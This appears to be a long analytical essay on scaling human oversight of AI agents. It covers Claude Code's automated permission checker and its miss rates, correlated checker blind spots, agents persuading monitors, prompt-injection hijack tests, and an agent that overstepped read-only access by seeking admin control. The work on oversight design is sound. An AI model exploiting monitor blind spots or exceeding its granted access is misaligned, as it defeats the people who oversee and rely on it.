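A manager with 2,500 drafts to approve signs them all but has almost no control over them. When the agents' quality rises from 90% to 99%, each draft she judges also improves the result by only a tenth as much. In the model, a superior therefore checks each subordinate less when she has more of them or trusts them more. Some apparent carelessness is a reasonable response to good proposals.

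Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because subordinates try harder to find good projects when their superior is too busy to overrule them. AI agents presumably don't need this encouragement, so a company that overloads the people supervising them would lose control without gaining any extra effort.

Contingent delegation is a middle option between approving everything and giving the decision away. The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior reviews the work later and stops it only if the harm is serious enough to justify reversing it. This would suit an insurer's payouts, because the company can usually absorb or correct a $200 overpayment, but not its refusals to cover urgent operations.

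### Permission requests in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the approval fatigue that followed, in which people take less care when they have to approve many similar requests. Users accepted 93% of the requests. By August they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

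Users approved 97% of commands, but they may still have been reading them, because most commands are routine and a careful programmer would approve those too. They also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to object when it asked them about the work as a whole. About 62% of users had at some point switched off approval requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off.

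Anthropic tested users' care more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. An automated checker then judged the same commands. The results imply this breakdown:

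| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the checker caught 89%. If both had needed to approve each command, they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the checker alone.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After fifty or more requests, they blocked about 5%, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can explain this decline but not the low rate at the start, so shorter sessions would not have made the testers good reviewers.

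Programmers protecting their own company's database would probably have been more careful than testers with nothing to lose, but to match the checker they would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did.

The checker did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from employees' sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated one user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

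Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. In 6.3% of the sessions where people approved the actions, an AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which method to use and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either method leads to harm in ordinary use.

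### What happened when the checker took over

The checker is itself an AI system. It skips actions that change nothing or that a programmer can easily undo, and examines the rest for serious harm and for whether the user authorised them. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, but after repeated blocks the agent has to ask a person. At Anthropic, the checker stopped an agent that was supposed to arrange read-only access to billing records but tried to grant full administrative control.

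In the March tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or two in every 500. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 500 requests would need almost an hour and a half.

Anthropic reports that teams and enterprises that adopted automatic checking produced about 25% more pull requests. Part of this increase may reflect the kind of teams that chose to adopt it. If the checker did cause the increase, individual permissions had been holding back a substantial amount of work. But at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company and Anthropic customer, agents run overnight and engineers still review the finished changes in the morning. More pull requests give those engineers more to review, and Chen and Stratton found that firms lost most of the gains from coding agents in code review.

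Reviewing finished code is also harder to automate than blocking dangerous commands. Even if a command is safe to run, the program the agent is writing may do the wrong thing. The Decoder reports that an automated reviewer at Anthropic would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, and that human code review had become the company's bottleneck.

On 14 August 2026, automatic checking became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Large enterprises had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its other Claude apps and again promised to notify enterprise administrators before switching their organisations over.

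Administrators can require automatic checking for everyone in their company or turn it off. They therefore still have the authority to approve, but they approve a policy instead of individual commands, so the attention required of them no longer grows with the number of commands.

Anthropic designed the checker and published the tests, and it benefits from these results because customers can use its agents for longer when nobody has to keep approving their actions. Apollo Research, an outside British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, attacked the checker in a two-week trial. The checker missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

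In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's agents with malicious instructions hidden in material they read, and none succeeded while the checker was on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models without the checker, so the test provides little evidence of how well the checker works.

In March, Anthropic warned that the checker did not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and it still tells users to review those changes themselves. The testers' poor results don't contradict this advice if people review only a few important changes and give each one enough time. Asking them to approve every command makes that kind of review less likely.

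### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a stronger example of machines taking over approval. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Unlike Anthropic's checker, it doesn't estimate whether a step looks right, and it applies the same rules whether the proof was written by an AI system or a famous mathematician.

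Several of the most important AI-written results of 2026 came with proofs of this kind. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result and its Lean proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. Both proofs had Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

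People still have to check whether the formal statement says what mathematicians meant. Suppose someone wants a theorem about all prime numbers greater than two but accidentally writes "all even prime numbers greater than two". No such numbers exist, so Lean would correctly accept a proof that every one of them is divisible by seventeen, even though the theorem would be worthless.

Definitions need the same care. A result about four-dimensional spheres can be misleading if the file defines a sphere incorrectly, even if a computer has checked the proof. Mathematicians can reuse a definition once they have agreed on it, so this work decreases as their shared library grows, though a theorem in a new field may still need many new definitions.

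Reading the statement usually takes far less time than checking the proof. If a specialist would need six months to check a long proof by hand but two days to examine its statement and definitions, Lean reduces her time by a factor of about sixty. A proof ten times as long would take her the same two days. In the throughput formula, h would then depend on how complicated the claim is rather than how much work went into proving it.

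Someone also has to decide what a result is good for. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so after its refutation researchers had to work out what they could still say about those problems. Other researchers posted simpler versions of the refutation within days. Lean had already verified the result, but a simpler proof can help people understand why it is true and use the idea elsewhere.

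Computer-checked proofs would not have solved STOC's problem of too many submissions either. If all 1,665 papers had come with Lean proofs, reviewers could have spent less time looking for errors, but they would still have had to choose which results deserved a place at the conference.

Automatic checking may also help AI improve. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models. Developers have also focused on programming and mathematics, so easy checking may not be the only reason for the difference.

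Outside mathematics, people can use the same approach when they can write down exactly what they want. An insurer can specify how to calculate a payout and have a computer prove that its program follows the specification. Specifying when a refusal is reasonable would be much harder, because people would have to settle most of the difficult cases first. In Catalini and colleagues' model, checks that a machine can perform stop counting as human verification, so people are left with the checks that nobody has managed to specify.

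### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An AI checker may miss an error because it would have made the same one. This is most likely when the checker and the agent are copies of one model, but models from different developers can also learn the same misconception from similar training data.

Suppose the insurer's agents get 200 of 10,000 drafts wrong, and a checker misses 11% of the mistakes it can recognise. The table compares a case in which the mistakes are unrelated to the checker's weaknesses with one in which half of them come from a misreading that every checker shares.

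| Checking | Wrong drafts left if mistakes are unrelated | Wrong drafts left if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| One AI checker | 22 | 111 |
| Two AI checkers | 2 | 101 |

A second checker removes nine-tenths of the errors that the first one missed if their mistakes are unrelated, but only about a tenth if they share mistakes. Running a hundred copies of the checker would not stop the insurer from sending out the hundred drafts that every copy misreads.

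This is a good argument for having a reviewer with different weaknesses look at some of the drafts. The reviewer could be a person, but the permission experiment suggests that people don't always catch what an AI checker misses. Testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the checker caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Some of the missed commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise. Testers caught only six commands that the checker missed, so the numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that hurried human approval makes up for an AI checker's blind spots.

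Checks that don't rely on another model's opinion are more reliable. The proof checker Lean can verify proofs, and running a program can show whether it produces the right output. An insurer could plant drafts with known errors among the real ones to find out which errors its checkers miss. These methods help only with mistakes that people have thought to test for, so a wrong assumption in the test can still go unnoticed.

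An agent might also persuade its checker to approve something harmful. To make this harder, Anthropic designed its checker to judge what an agent does without relying on the agent's explanation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that using AI to watch AI is now common, but that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

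The miss rate is hard to measure for rare, serious errors. Anthropic had only 52 real examples for its March test, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in an ordinary session and someone to record it. If those examples were a random sample, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. A company that automates approval therefore still needs people to find and study failures, although it may need far fewer people for this than for approving every action.

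### How Anthropic oversees its own agents

In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how the company oversees its agents, how much of its research is led by AI, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that agents increasingly hand dozens of tasks to other agents, which makes their work harder for people to follow.

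In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's measurements. Automated monitors covered all the agents' actions and blocked one in 50,000. People reviewed about fifty cases a week.

The insurer's claims manager can handle exactly fifty cases a week. If each took forty-five minutes, one full-time employee could review them all. Yet at the same company, agents spend about 80% of their working sessions waiting for people. The two findings are compatible because automatic checking is also the default for Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, so its agents are probably waiting mostly for someone to tell them what to do next or review their work, and only occasionally for permission to act.

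A monitor with 100% coverage checks every action, but it may miss some harmful ones. Suppose agents take a million actions and the monitor blocks twenty, all of them harmful. If it catches 89% of harmful actions, two or three have got through. If it catches only 10%, 180 have got through. The coverage and blocking rates are the same in both cases. Park notes that to judge how well the monitor works, outsiders would need to know how often it detects known misbehaviour and to attack the system independently.

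Anthropic's research measurements cover direction as well as approval. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated with people. Wheatley says the difference between collaborating and leading is who makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

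These ratings have the same weakness as other AI checks. If Claude misjudges how much a human researcher contributed, a second copy may misjudge it in the same way. Park suggests having a third party or another company's model check the ratings. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators roughly the same access to its data as its own risk assessment teams. In METR's November assessment, however, the company kept the right to redact any non-public information.

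None of the research was fully autonomous, so Anthropic's employees still had formal authority over the work Claude led. Their real authority depended on whether they understood that work well enough to overrule Claude when it chose badly. An employee who reads the final results can cancel a failed project, but she may never learn about a better one that Claude decided not to pursue.

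## How fast a track record can earn trust

The claims manager can stop reading every draft sooner if her AI agents build up a track record quickly. She can use simple statistics to estimate how long that record has to be.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agents get 3% of drafts wrong. Each draft then has a 97% chance of being right, and the chance that 100 in a row are all right is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5%. So if the manager checks 100 drafts and finds no mistakes, either the agents' failure rate is below 3% or she has had the kind of luck that comes at most one time in twenty. Statisticians say she has 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%. After n cases without a failure, the rule is approximately

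failure rate < 3 ÷ n

A run of 500 clean cases therefore puts the rate below 0.6%, and a run of 3,000 puts it below 0.1%. The agents may be far better than that, but records this short can't prove it.

A single failure doesn't ruin the record. It changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the manager would need roughly 790 cases to reach the same 0.6%. But the rule holds only if future cases resemble past ones. If all 500 claims were for burst pipes, she has learned very little about how the agents handle floods.

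The time all this takes depends on how many cases the agents can get through and how soon their mistakes come to light:

time = 3 ÷ (tolerable failure rate × number of agents × cases per agent per day) + delay before mistakes appear

If the insurer can tolerate one wrong decision in a thousand, it needs 3,000 clean cases. The table assumes that each agent handles twenty-five claims a day.

| Agents | Time to handle 3,000 claims | Total if mistakes appear within a day | Total if mistakes take eighteen months to appear |
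|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 days | 121 days | 22 months |
| 10 | 12 days | 13 days | Just over 18 months |
| 100 | About a day | About 2 days | 18 months |

Extra agents nearly eliminate the wait for a track record when mistakes appear quickly. But if mistakes take eighteen months to appear, extra agents can't shorten that delay, which Catalini and colleagues would call feedback latency.

Building the record can also take a lot of a manager's attention. If only a person can tell whether a draft is right, the claims manager can check ten a day, so 3,000 drafts take her 300 working days, however many agents she has. Proving a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take her about thirteen years. Still, she has to build the record only once, whereas she would never finish approving every draft. The company could also divide the checking among several managers.

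### What more copies cannot speed up

Copies of one model may all fail in the same unusual situation, such as a hurricane that brings in thousands of claims unlike any the model has seen. A thousand agents that go through one hurricane have had only one trial. The 3/n rule then applies to years instead of claims. Two years without such a disaster give 95% confidence only that such disasters happen less than 1.5 times a year on average. Showing that they happen less than once a decade would take thirty years without one. An insurer that operates in several countries can learn faster, because each has its own storms and changes in the law.

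Companies also keep replacing their models. An insurer that installs a new one every four months will have done so four times before the first lawsuits show how good the original model's refusals were. The new model probably shares much of its design and training with the old one, so the old record is still some evidence about the new one, but the insurer can't simply add the two models' cases together.

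### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars have the best-documented track record of any AI system that people trust with their lives. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

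Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. But no real fleet has a perfect record, and proving that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer than ruling out that it is worse. The smaller the improvement, the longer it takes. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference, and a fleet with a rate 5% below would need 215 billion. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need only about 1.1 billion miles.

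They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before releasing them. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that these calculations ignore everything known about an autonomous car except its mileage. He argues that nobody would develop such a car without precautions that give some confidence in it before it goes on the road. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much safe driving adds to that confidence.

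The difference can be large. Suppose thorough testing has left an insurer 90% sure that a new agent gets one claim in 10,000 wrong, with a 10% chance that it gets one in 100 wrong. After 300 clean cases, the chance that the agent has the higher error rate falls to about 0.6%. An insurer that started by giving each error rate a 50% chance would need about 520 clean cases to become equally sure. Testing in advance can therefore replace part of the record, if the insurer has good reason to believe the tests.

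### What Waymo's record has earned

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about sixteen months. Their 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years, unless the fleet grows or the cars are much more than 20% safer than people.

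Waymo's results suggest that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, which allows a meaningful comparison after fewer miles than deaths alone would. Over 170.7 million miles to December 2025, its cars were in about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about thirty-eight. With so few crashes, luck may have played a part, but if the human figure is right, Waymo's true rate is very unlikely to be more than about a fifth of the human rate. With the miles to June 2026 included, Waymo puts the reduction at 95%.

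Waymo made these calculations itself, although it used crash reports that it must file with a federal regulator. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study by an institute funded by American insurers, which found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, close to Waymo's figure of 82%. The reduction in crashes of all kinds was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. A good record in one place is therefore an imperfect guide to another, and Waymo has to build up miles in each new city. Waymo left Atlanta out of its own comparison until Waymo (2026), which has figures up to March.

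This record has not led regulators to approve each request faster. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of its decisions.

| What Waymo asked for | Submitted | Approved | Wait |
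|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless service in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 2022 | August 2023 | 241 days |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 | 42 days |
| More of the Bay Area, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 | 54 days |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new type of vehicle | January 2026 | August 2026 | 198 days |

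The first approval took the longest, as one would expect if trust accumulates, but the latest took more than three times as long as the one before. Waymo had driven far more miles by then, but the commission's staff and San Diego's transit agency raised concerns that crash statistics don't settle. The staff asked, among other things, how the company stops children from riding alone and protects passengers during a major disruption. The transit agency, which objected to the expansion, feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks, which a power cut in San Francisco had shown could happen.

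Regulators can also withdraw permission. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the DMV barred the company from those freeways on 11 November 2026. Three cars had driven into a closed construction area, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents, changed its software and resumed the rides from late July.

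Imposing the ban over four cars was less of an overreaction than it may seem for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, because most of those miles were irrelevant. The human benchmark in the company's published comparison covered surface streets but not freeways, and miles driven in open lanes don't show how a car handles closed ones. The relevant sample size was the number of freeway closures the cars had encountered since the software changed, which was presumably small. Three cars also made the same mistake in the same closure, as cars running the same software tend to do.

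Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six recalls of Waymo's fleet, including ones for driving onto flooded roads and for behaviour around stopped school buses. Each concerned a particular situation rather than bad driving in general. A company can correct such a fault in every car at once, but each correction also changes the system whose record people are relying on. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that these constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions. He also thinks that cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers before companies expand widely.

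Regulators can lose confidence in a whole company too. Waymo's former rival Cruise lost its California permits to carry the public and to test cars without a human operator.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Regulators in Utah decided in advance how much evidence each step would require. Since January 2026, the state has let the health company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The AI checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and refers doubtful cases to a clinician.

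Physicians must approve the first 250 renewals before they go to a pharmacy and review the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, adds that the 250 approvals are required for each class of drug and that physicians will later check a random sample of about 10%. The table gives the failure rate each stage could rule out if physicians found no mistakes, assuming 10,000 renewals in the sampling stage.

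| Stage | Renewals checked so far | Failure rate with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each renewal first | 250 | Below 1.2% |
| A physician reviews each renewal afterwards | 1,250 | Below 0.24% |
| Physicians check a 10% sample | 2,250 | Below 0.13% |

These limits are reasonable for ordinary mistakes but weak for rare, dangerous ones. If one renewal in 10,000 would kill the patient, 1,250 cases would have only about a 12% chance of including one. Utah has reduced this danger by restricting the pilot to renewals of drugs that a doctor has already prescribed.

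The steps also shift some risk to patients. A physician who reviews a renewal afterwards may not find a mistake until the patient has taken the drug. Utah could have required advance approval for longer, but that would have left physicians less time for other patients.

Early in Utah's pilot, physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI less often than the company had led officials to expect. A state spokesperson says in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) that Doctronic's data from before the pilot showed its AI agreeing with doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew in the first five months. Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, since two physicians may disagree with each other, and the sample was small.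 The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. Even so, a company's tests before release can't replace monitoring the system in use.

The pilot was still in its first stage after those five months. An AI system could process 250 renewals in minutes, but 250 patients first have to request renewals for drugs in the same class. A shortage of patients would explain why the number of copies of the system made no difference, though it may not be the reason for the slow start.

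Once the pilot reaches the sampling stage, physicians' attention may matter much less, because the 3/n rule depends on the number of renewals they check, not their share of the total. If they check 3,000 and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% whether the AI has issued 30,000 renewals or 3 million. But a 0.1% failure rate would mean 30 mistakes in 30,000 renewals and 3,000 in 3 million. A state that wanted to keep the total number of mistakes constant would need its physicians to check more renewals as the system grew.

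### Programmers who stop approving

Programmers usually find out within minutes whether code runs, so they can build up experience with an agent much faster than an insurer can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than fifty sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

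More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. This takes less attention, but it works only if the user notices a problem in time to stop it.

The study compares different users, so it doesn't prove that experience changes anyone's mind. It covered people who had signed up since September 2025, and those who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Programmers who dislike the agent would have given up long before that. Some of those who stayed may have wanted fewer approvals from the start and only later found the setting.

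Trust seems to have lagged behind what the agent could do. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of its turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The length rose gradually and did not jump when Anthropic released a better model, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust was one of several causes. It concludes that existing models could handle more independence than people gave them. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but better models alone do not easily explain the gradual rise.

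If every user had to go through 750 sessions before trusting the agent, adoption would be slow however good its overall record was. Even after 750 sessions without a serious accident, a user could conclude only that the accident rate is below 0.4% per session. The developer can learn much more from millions of sessions and pass the benefit on to new users. Anthropic did something like this when it made automated permission checks the default in August 2026. New users then started by giving the agent a degree of independence that earlier users had granted only after months of practice. This saves much time, but people have to rely on the seller's account of the record.

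### When companies become more cautious

Trust in agents can fall. The technology publication VentureBeat surveyed businesses in July and August 2026 about whether AI agents could change live systems after passing automated tests, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% to 56%. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

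About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at organisations that used such agents. Even with a random sample of that size, the 56% could be off by about nine percentage points. The sample wasn't random, because VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to answer, and different people did so each month. A larger share of the August group made the final decision on buying AI, but the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

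A drop this large in one month is probably partly due to a change in who replied. The question also combines companies' practices with their plans. In August, 32% already allowed some unreviewed changes and another 24% were working towards it, so the total could have fallen because companies abandoned their plans, even if none withdrew permission from an agent.

There was good reason for caution, however. Of the organisations that tested AI before releasing it, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. The survey doesn't establish that these failures caused the change of mind. The same companies kept buying testing tools, and use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59%. They apparently found automated tests useful but weren't willing to base the final decision on them alone.

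### What money, scale and testing can change

An insurer with enough money can shorten most of the wait. It can run more agents, hire more people to check their work, and have them focus on unusual claims instead of waiting for those to turn up. It can also avoid much of the eighteen-month delay by testing a new model on claims from two years ago. The lawsuits over those claims have already arrived, so the insurer could compare the model's decisions with thousands of known outcomes in an afternoon.

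Old claims are an incomplete test of a new model, though. If the insurer paid a claim that the model would refuse, nobody knows whether the customer would have sued. The model's training data may also have included accounts of some of the cases, and fraudsters will have invented new tricks since. An archive is most useful for rejecting bad models early, and the insurer would still need some live experience before it trusted a good one.

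How fast a track record can earn trust therefore depends largely on how soon mistakes appear. For work whose mistakes appear quickly, such as most programming, a large company can gather enough evidence in days or weeks. For refused claims, or medicines whose harm takes years to appear, no amount of spending can remove all of the wait. The wait delays adoption but doesn't cap it, because a record long enough to justify trusting one agent also justifies trusting a thousand copies doing the same work, except for failures they would all share.

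Rapid progress in AI could make this delay recur. A company that always installs the newest model will have only a short record for it, even if each model is better than the last. An insurer might reasonably keep a two-year-old model for refusing claims, because it knows that model's mistakes, and use newer models to calculate payouts, where it would notice an error the same day.

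## Whether competition removes human approval

An insurer that waits for a long track record before it lets AI agents act alone could lose customers to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues, among others, expect this kind of competition to remove human approval even if most people would prefer to keep it. How soon that could happen depends on how much faster firms without human approval grow and how much they pay for their mistakes.

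### How fast firms without approval could take over

Suppose insurers that have dropped approval start with 1% of the market, so they have $1 of business for every $99 the others have. They reach half the market once that ratio has risen 99-fold. With continuous compounding, this takes

years to reach half the market = ln(99) ÷ lead in growth ≈ 4.6 ÷ lead in growth

If firms that drop human approval grow 20 percentage points a year faster than firms that keep it, they need about 23 years to go from 1% of the market to half. If they grow 100 points faster, they need less than five. At the slower pace, they take about twelve years just to reach 10%, so human approval could look safe for a long time.

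Approval could disappear sooner than this, because insurers that are losing customers can drop it too. It could also last longer, because few advantages raise a firm's growth for 23 years. If dropping approval gives an insurer a one-time cost saving, it can cut its prices once, and its growth advantage will shrink after the most price-conscious customers have switched.

Mistakes also reduce the lead:

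lead in growth = growth gained by dropping approval − (total cost of mistakes × share the firm pays)

The table assumes that agents' mistakes would take 25 points a year off a firm's growth if it paid for all of them.

| Share of the cost the firm pays | Years to half the market if dropping approval adds 20 points | Years if it adds 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 46 | 5.1 |
| 60% | 92 | 5.4 |
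| 80% | Never | 5.7 |
| 100% | Never, and they lose ground | 6.1 |

With a gain of 20 points, the advantage disappears once firms pay for four-fifths of the harm. But with a gain of 100 points, even making them pay for all of it delays the takeover by only a year and a half. Liability laws strict enough to preserve human approval today might therefore fail to do so once AI is much more productive, unless mistakes also become more expensive.

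Catalini and colleagues give another reason to expect too little checking. When one firm studies how its agents fail, it produces tools and safety knowledge that its rivals can also use. The firm pays for all of the work but gets only a small part of the benefit.

The table uses average costs, but a rare disaster may come too late to influence anyone's choice. Suppose every insurer without human approval uses the same model, and a flaw that would bankrupt them all comes to light about once in twenty years. Their chance of winning half the market before that happens is roughly one in three with a 20-point lead and about four in five with a 100-point lead.

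### Stock trading: limits instead of approvals

By 2010, a single trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second to American stock exchanges. If a person took ten seconds to approve each order, keeping up would have required 10,000 people, and many prices would have changed before the orders were approved.

Hedge funds and other customers were already trading through brokers' connections to the exchanges with little involvement from the brokers. Some brokers offered "naked" access, where no person or automated system checked an order before it reached the exchange. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), these arrangements let customers trade faster, pay less and keep their strategies private, and let brokers compete for more business.

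The SEC worried about how much damage a faulty program could do before anyone noticed. In its example, a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. After two minutes, it has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule ended naked access by requiring brokers to set credit or capital limits in advance and use systems that block orders that exceed them or look like mistakes. It did not require a person to approve each order. The broker must control these systems itself, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The human work therefore doesn't grow with the number of orders.

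Brokers had to comply from July 2011. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The SEC (2013) traced the loss to an unused function that Knight had left in its order-routing program and had accidentally broken in 2005. A botched update in July 2012 reactivated it. The program no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, it sent over 4 million orders when it had 212 to fill.

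A person approving each order would probably have noticed the repetition quickly, but a simple program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have detected it too. The SEC listed such a comparison among the controls Knight lacked. Staff also had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

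Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Its trading loss was almost forty times as large and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its controls, but even after a loss this large it did not bring back human approval of orders. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, now also requires people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register, according to its *Market Access Rule*.

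Such limits work well when a mistake shows up as an unusual number. An insurer could let agents pay claims of up to $5,000 and stop them if the day's total passed $200,000. Wrongful refusals are harder to catch this way, because they reduce spending. The insurer could halt its agents if the refusal rate doubled, but an agent that misread one clause might raise the rate only from 10% to 12%.

### Airliners: why there are still two pilots

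European rules still require two pilots on all commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*). Checking what the first pilot does is an important part of the second pilot's job, though not all of it.

AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that Airbus and Dassault proposed relaxing the rule to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Airlines could then operate some long flights with two pilots instead of three or four.

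The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study to find out whether having one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours at a time would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Current guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes while the other flies. Rutten and colleagues drew on interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments.

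The results were mixed. In one experiment, pilots who had to wake up early performed no worse, but few people took part, and earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after one member had slept. In another experiment, most participants struggled to follow the rule that a pilot who has just woken up must wait before taking part. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems that would help that pilot catch up, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

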